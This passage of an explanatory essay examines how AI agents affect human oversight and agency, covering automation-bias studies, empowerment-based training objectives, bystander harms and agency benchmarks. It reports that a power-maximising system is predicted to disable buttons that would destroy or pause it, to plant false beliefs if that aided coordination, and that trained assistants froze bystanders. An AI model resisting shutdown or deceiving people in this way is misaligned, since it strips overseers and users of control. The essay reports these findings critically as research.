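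Another proposal is for the system to argue both sides. Every agent in the coin-flip trial had one side to argue for, so the trial cannot show whether a balanced agent would have left more to the analysts. In numerical work, an agent could go further and run every combination of the open choices, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. The four two-way choices in the trial make 16 analyses. If 15 of them favoured extending the farm programme, the agent's leanings would hardly matter, but if only eight did, the cooperative's board would know that the analysis had not settled the question. The agent might still influence the result by determining which choices to include.

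Asking the user questions also takes time. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. An agent that asked about every open choice would lose much of the speed people use it for. It seems better to ask only when the answer would change the result and a mistake would be hard to undo.

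### Checking the work

The evidence that explanations help users check AI recommendations is poor. Heydari cites research in which explanations made people accept recommendations more often without helping them tell good ones from bad. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a 2023 study in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

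Training people to evaluate AI doesn't fully protect them either. Bihorac also describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered this skill. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI system. Physicians whose system made errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose system made no errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

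Interfaces that force people to engage more deliberately work better. Heydari reports that they reduced overreliance but took extra effort. A simple version would make the user wait before accepting an answer.

That effort is hard to make when agents produce so much. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so someone who could spare four hours of a 40-hour week would read a fifth of it.

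In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) complain that companies tell users to double-check AI output but give them almost no means of doing so. They propose designs to support overseers' judgement but have not tested them. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 researchers for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, and some of them already compare AI answers with the original publications. Ai2 adds that scientists may also need to know which sources an agent left out and which files it opened. It suggests testing whether agents overlook contradictory evidence, which might reveal some biases as well as errors.

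An AI system can also direct people's attention to the cases that most need it. Heydari describes a mammography trial in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination, and helped them detect cancers. Compared with two radiologists working without AI, this cut the reading workload by 44% while finding a similar number of cancers. A follow-up found that the AI-supported screening caught a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. This is good evidence that people can check less without getting worse results, at least where mistakes later come to light. But if an agent steered a reviewer away from the choices where its bias mattered, no comparable later event would reveal it.

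A second opinion from another model is easy to get, but it is less useful when the two models are similar. Suppose 100 questions each have two defensible answers. If the models' preferences were unrelated, they would disagree on about 50 questions, and each disagreement would show the user that there was a choice to make. If the models had the same preferences on 80 questions and unrelated preferences on the other 20, they would disagree on only about ten.

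The two coding agents in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* reached almost the same average estimate of immigration's effect. They may both have been right or may have shared a bias, and a reader couldn't tell which from their agreement alone. The human teams' results varied with their beliefs, which would have given a reader more warning that the method was open to dispute.

### Practice without AI

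In Park and colleagues' simulation, people kept more of their skill when the AI was sometimes unavailable. An organisation could schedule such breaks by having its staff do a tenth of their tasks without AI. If AI halves the time a task takes, this adds 10% to the total working time compared with using AI for every task. If AI cuts the time to a tenth, it adds 90%. Practice adds proportionally more time as AI improves, so organisations will be most tempted to drop it when their dependence on AI is growing fastest.

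People may still be able to use some AI while practising, as the maths students' tutoring chatbot suggests. They can also limit their own use. One early-career biologist told Ai2 about deliberately using less AI while learning skills to pass on to future students. But an employee with a deadline has less reason to keep this up than a biologist who plans to teach.

Checking an agent's work can itself give people some practice. In a simulation by Heydari, reviewing work at different stages of a project built up people's expertise. Assigning reviews according to how their skills had developed produced better results than the best fixed schedule, and a simple priority rule achieved nearly all of that gain. It is still unclear whether this works with real staff, who may learn less from reading an agent's work than from doing their own.

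Practice days are also a problem for hospitals, because patients treated on those days would go without the AI's help. Doctors could practise on recorded cases instead, but they can't practise moving the instrument on a recorded colonoscopy.

### Training a system to widen people's choices

Some researchers want to train the system to aim at increasing what people can do. Many of them build on a measure called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how strongly a person's actions can influence later states of the world, as the largest amount of information, in bits, that the person's choice of action could carry about those states.

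A woman in a hall tries one of four doors, each leading to a different room. If all the doors are unlocked, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two are locked, trying either of those leaves her in the hall, so there are three places she can end up and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a machine sends her to a random room whichever door she tries, her empowerment is zero, even though she could end up in any of the four rooms. An assistant that unlocks doors increases her empowerment without needing to know where she wants to go.

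Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this measure ignores people's goals and mistakes. They propose measuring power by the goals a person could attain. Leaving aside delays, and with the exponent they prefer, the formula is

power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where each p is the person's chance of attaining one possible goal if she pursues it. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain again has log₂ k bits. Squaring the chances favours reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit on both measures. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is also worth 1 bit of empowerment, but on Heitzig and Potham's measure it is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0.

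A system with this aim would limit the number of options it offers. Suppose a person is seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any one of the others. She gets what she wants 58% of the time with six options, but only 39% of the time with twelve. Her power is greatest with six options. The system would also sometimes ask her to confirm a command. If 10% of her commands are mistakes and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, asking once raises her expected result from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time doesn't improve it further.

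In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham tested a version of this aim in a small simulated world, where a locked door separated a person from the place she wanted to reach. A robot that did not know her goal learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of her way. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the original idea of empowerment to a language model that helps people write code. It trains the model to help a person solve more tasks more quickly, rather than to write what another model judges correct.

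A system with this aim would still have its leanings. Heitzig and Potham's measure treats all possible goals alike, so a list of six careers for Ruth would score the same whether or not journalism was one of them. They suggest a system could give more weight to the goals a person seems to have, but it would then have to guess what she wants, which the approach was supposed to avoid.

A more serious defect is that the system might stop people from getting rid of it. Heitzig and Potham predict that it would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. They are unsure whether this is undesirable, since the system would disable a button only when doing so increased human power by their measure. But a user who can't dismiss an adviser has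 lost an important part of control, however helpful the adviser is. The system might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. And it would reduce people's dependence on it only if designers made it assume that it might one day fail.

### What bystanders lose

An assistant that gives its user more choices can leave other people with fewer. A manager's assistant might keep booking the best meeting rooms before colleagues can. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this conflict in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the way. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

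| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze bystanders who came near the user, probably because bystanders could get in the way. Assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this because they were trained on the assumption that bystanders would move at random. Some harm came from neglect, as when an assistant left a bystander trapped in a corner that its user never needed to visit.

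Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. AI representatives that were each loyal to one person would presumably create similar conflicts wherever people compete for something scarce.

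Heitzig and Potham give the most protection to people with the least power. In one version of their formula, the system adds up 2^(−power) for everyone and tries to keep the total low. If Ann and Ben each have 1 bit of power, meaning a choice between two options, the total is ½ + ½ = 1. Leaving Ann with only one option in order to give Ben 1,024 would raise the total to slightly more than 1, so the system would not do it.

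### Scoring assistants on human agency

Researchers can also score existing assistants on how they treat users' decisions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours, using 500 invented messages for each behaviour. Another model graded the replies by deducting points for particular faults.

| Behaviour | Average score | Some higher and lower scores |
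|---|---|---|
| Asking for crucial missing information | 24% | 62–81% for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1; under 10% for 12 older models |
| Respecting the user's unusual values | 42% | Meta 56%, Anthropic 25% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% | xAI 51% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% | Anthropic 60%, xAI 18% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% | Claude Opus 4.1 62%, GPT-5 43% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33% | Claude 3.5 models 89–94%, Claude 4 models 12–24% |

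Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants. Still, they show that models can become more capable without better supporting users' agency. Newer models asked more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's became much more likely to act as a user's partner or professional adviser.

The test of unusual values comes close to measuring whether the outcome follows the user's aims. A simulated user might care a great deal about palindromes and have to choose between a palindrome and more money. A good assistant helps the user choose according to the user's own values. Anthropic's models did best overall across the six behaviours but worst on this one, often steering the user towards the conventional benefit. The test excludes political and religious values by design, although steering would matter more there.

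People agree only weakly about what supports agency. When 468 people rated 900 of the replies, an individual's ratings matched the others' average at only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The grading model matched the human average better, at 0.58. All the tests used single messages, so they cannot detect an assistant that gradually makes its user more reliant on it.

### Developers' rules and a duty of loyalty

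Leading developers have published rules on users' autonomy. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, forbids its models from steering users to serve the models' own agenda. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and not to encourage reliance that they would reject on reflection. But the companies can rewrite these documents. Both documents also let businesses restrict what the models do in their products, so a travel company's assistant might discuss only that company's hotels.

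A legal duty would be harder for a company to change. Lawyers, for example, have a duty of loyalty, so they must put their clients' interests before their own and avoid conflicts of interest. A client can sue a lawyer who breaks this duty, and the lawyer may lose the right to practise. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's personal data. If such a duty covered AI advisers, a developer could not legally take a hospital chain's money in secret to steer Ruth into pharmacy.

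Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, objected to Balkin's proposal because a company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns more when users stay online longer or buy from its partners, its managers can't easily put users first. Lawyers want to make money too, but most American states bar non-lawyers from owning law firms, partly to protect lawyers' independence. An AI adviser, by contrast, usually belongs to a company with outside investors.

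A duty of loyalty would also be hard to enforce when an adviser has a leaning that nobody paid for. If physiotherapy and pharmacy suit Ruth equally well, an adviser that favours pharmacy has not clearly betrayed her, and she would probably never find out. A regulator could look for suspicious patterns by sending an adviser many requests that differ in only one detail, such as which employer pays the developer. Mireshghallah's experiments with richer and poorer travellers used much the same method.

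### Users who want to defer

Some of these measures override the wishes of people who want the system to decide. In HumanAgencyBench's test of important decisions, the simulated user asks the assistant to choose, promises to act on the answer and gives a reason, such as stress. The assistant scores well by declining, even though this does not serve a user whose aim is to be spared the decision. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some people may prefer low-scoring assistants. An experienced user may know that a question is vague and still want the best guess immediately.

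Insisting on a human decision can also make the result worse. Heydari cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did much better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Raz's account would support deferring to the system in many such cases. The argument for deferring is weaker for decisions like Ruth's, where there may be no right answer apart from what she cares about.

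A user's wish to defer may also come from the system's earlier influence. Someone who has followed a system's advice for years may ask it to decide because deciding alone now feels difficult. The system can't easily tell this person from one who has thought it over and would rather spend the time on something else. Treating everyone as the first kind would be insulting and slow.

One compromise is to let people choose in advance how much to defer on each subject. Ruth might let the system pick her phone contract without asking, but want several options and the case for each in decisions about her career. Many people never change default settings, so the developer would still make this choice for many users. The system could ask Ruth once a year whether she wanted to keep the arrangement. That would interrupt her much less than confirming every choice, and would give her a chance to notice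 if she had drifted into deferring without meaning to.
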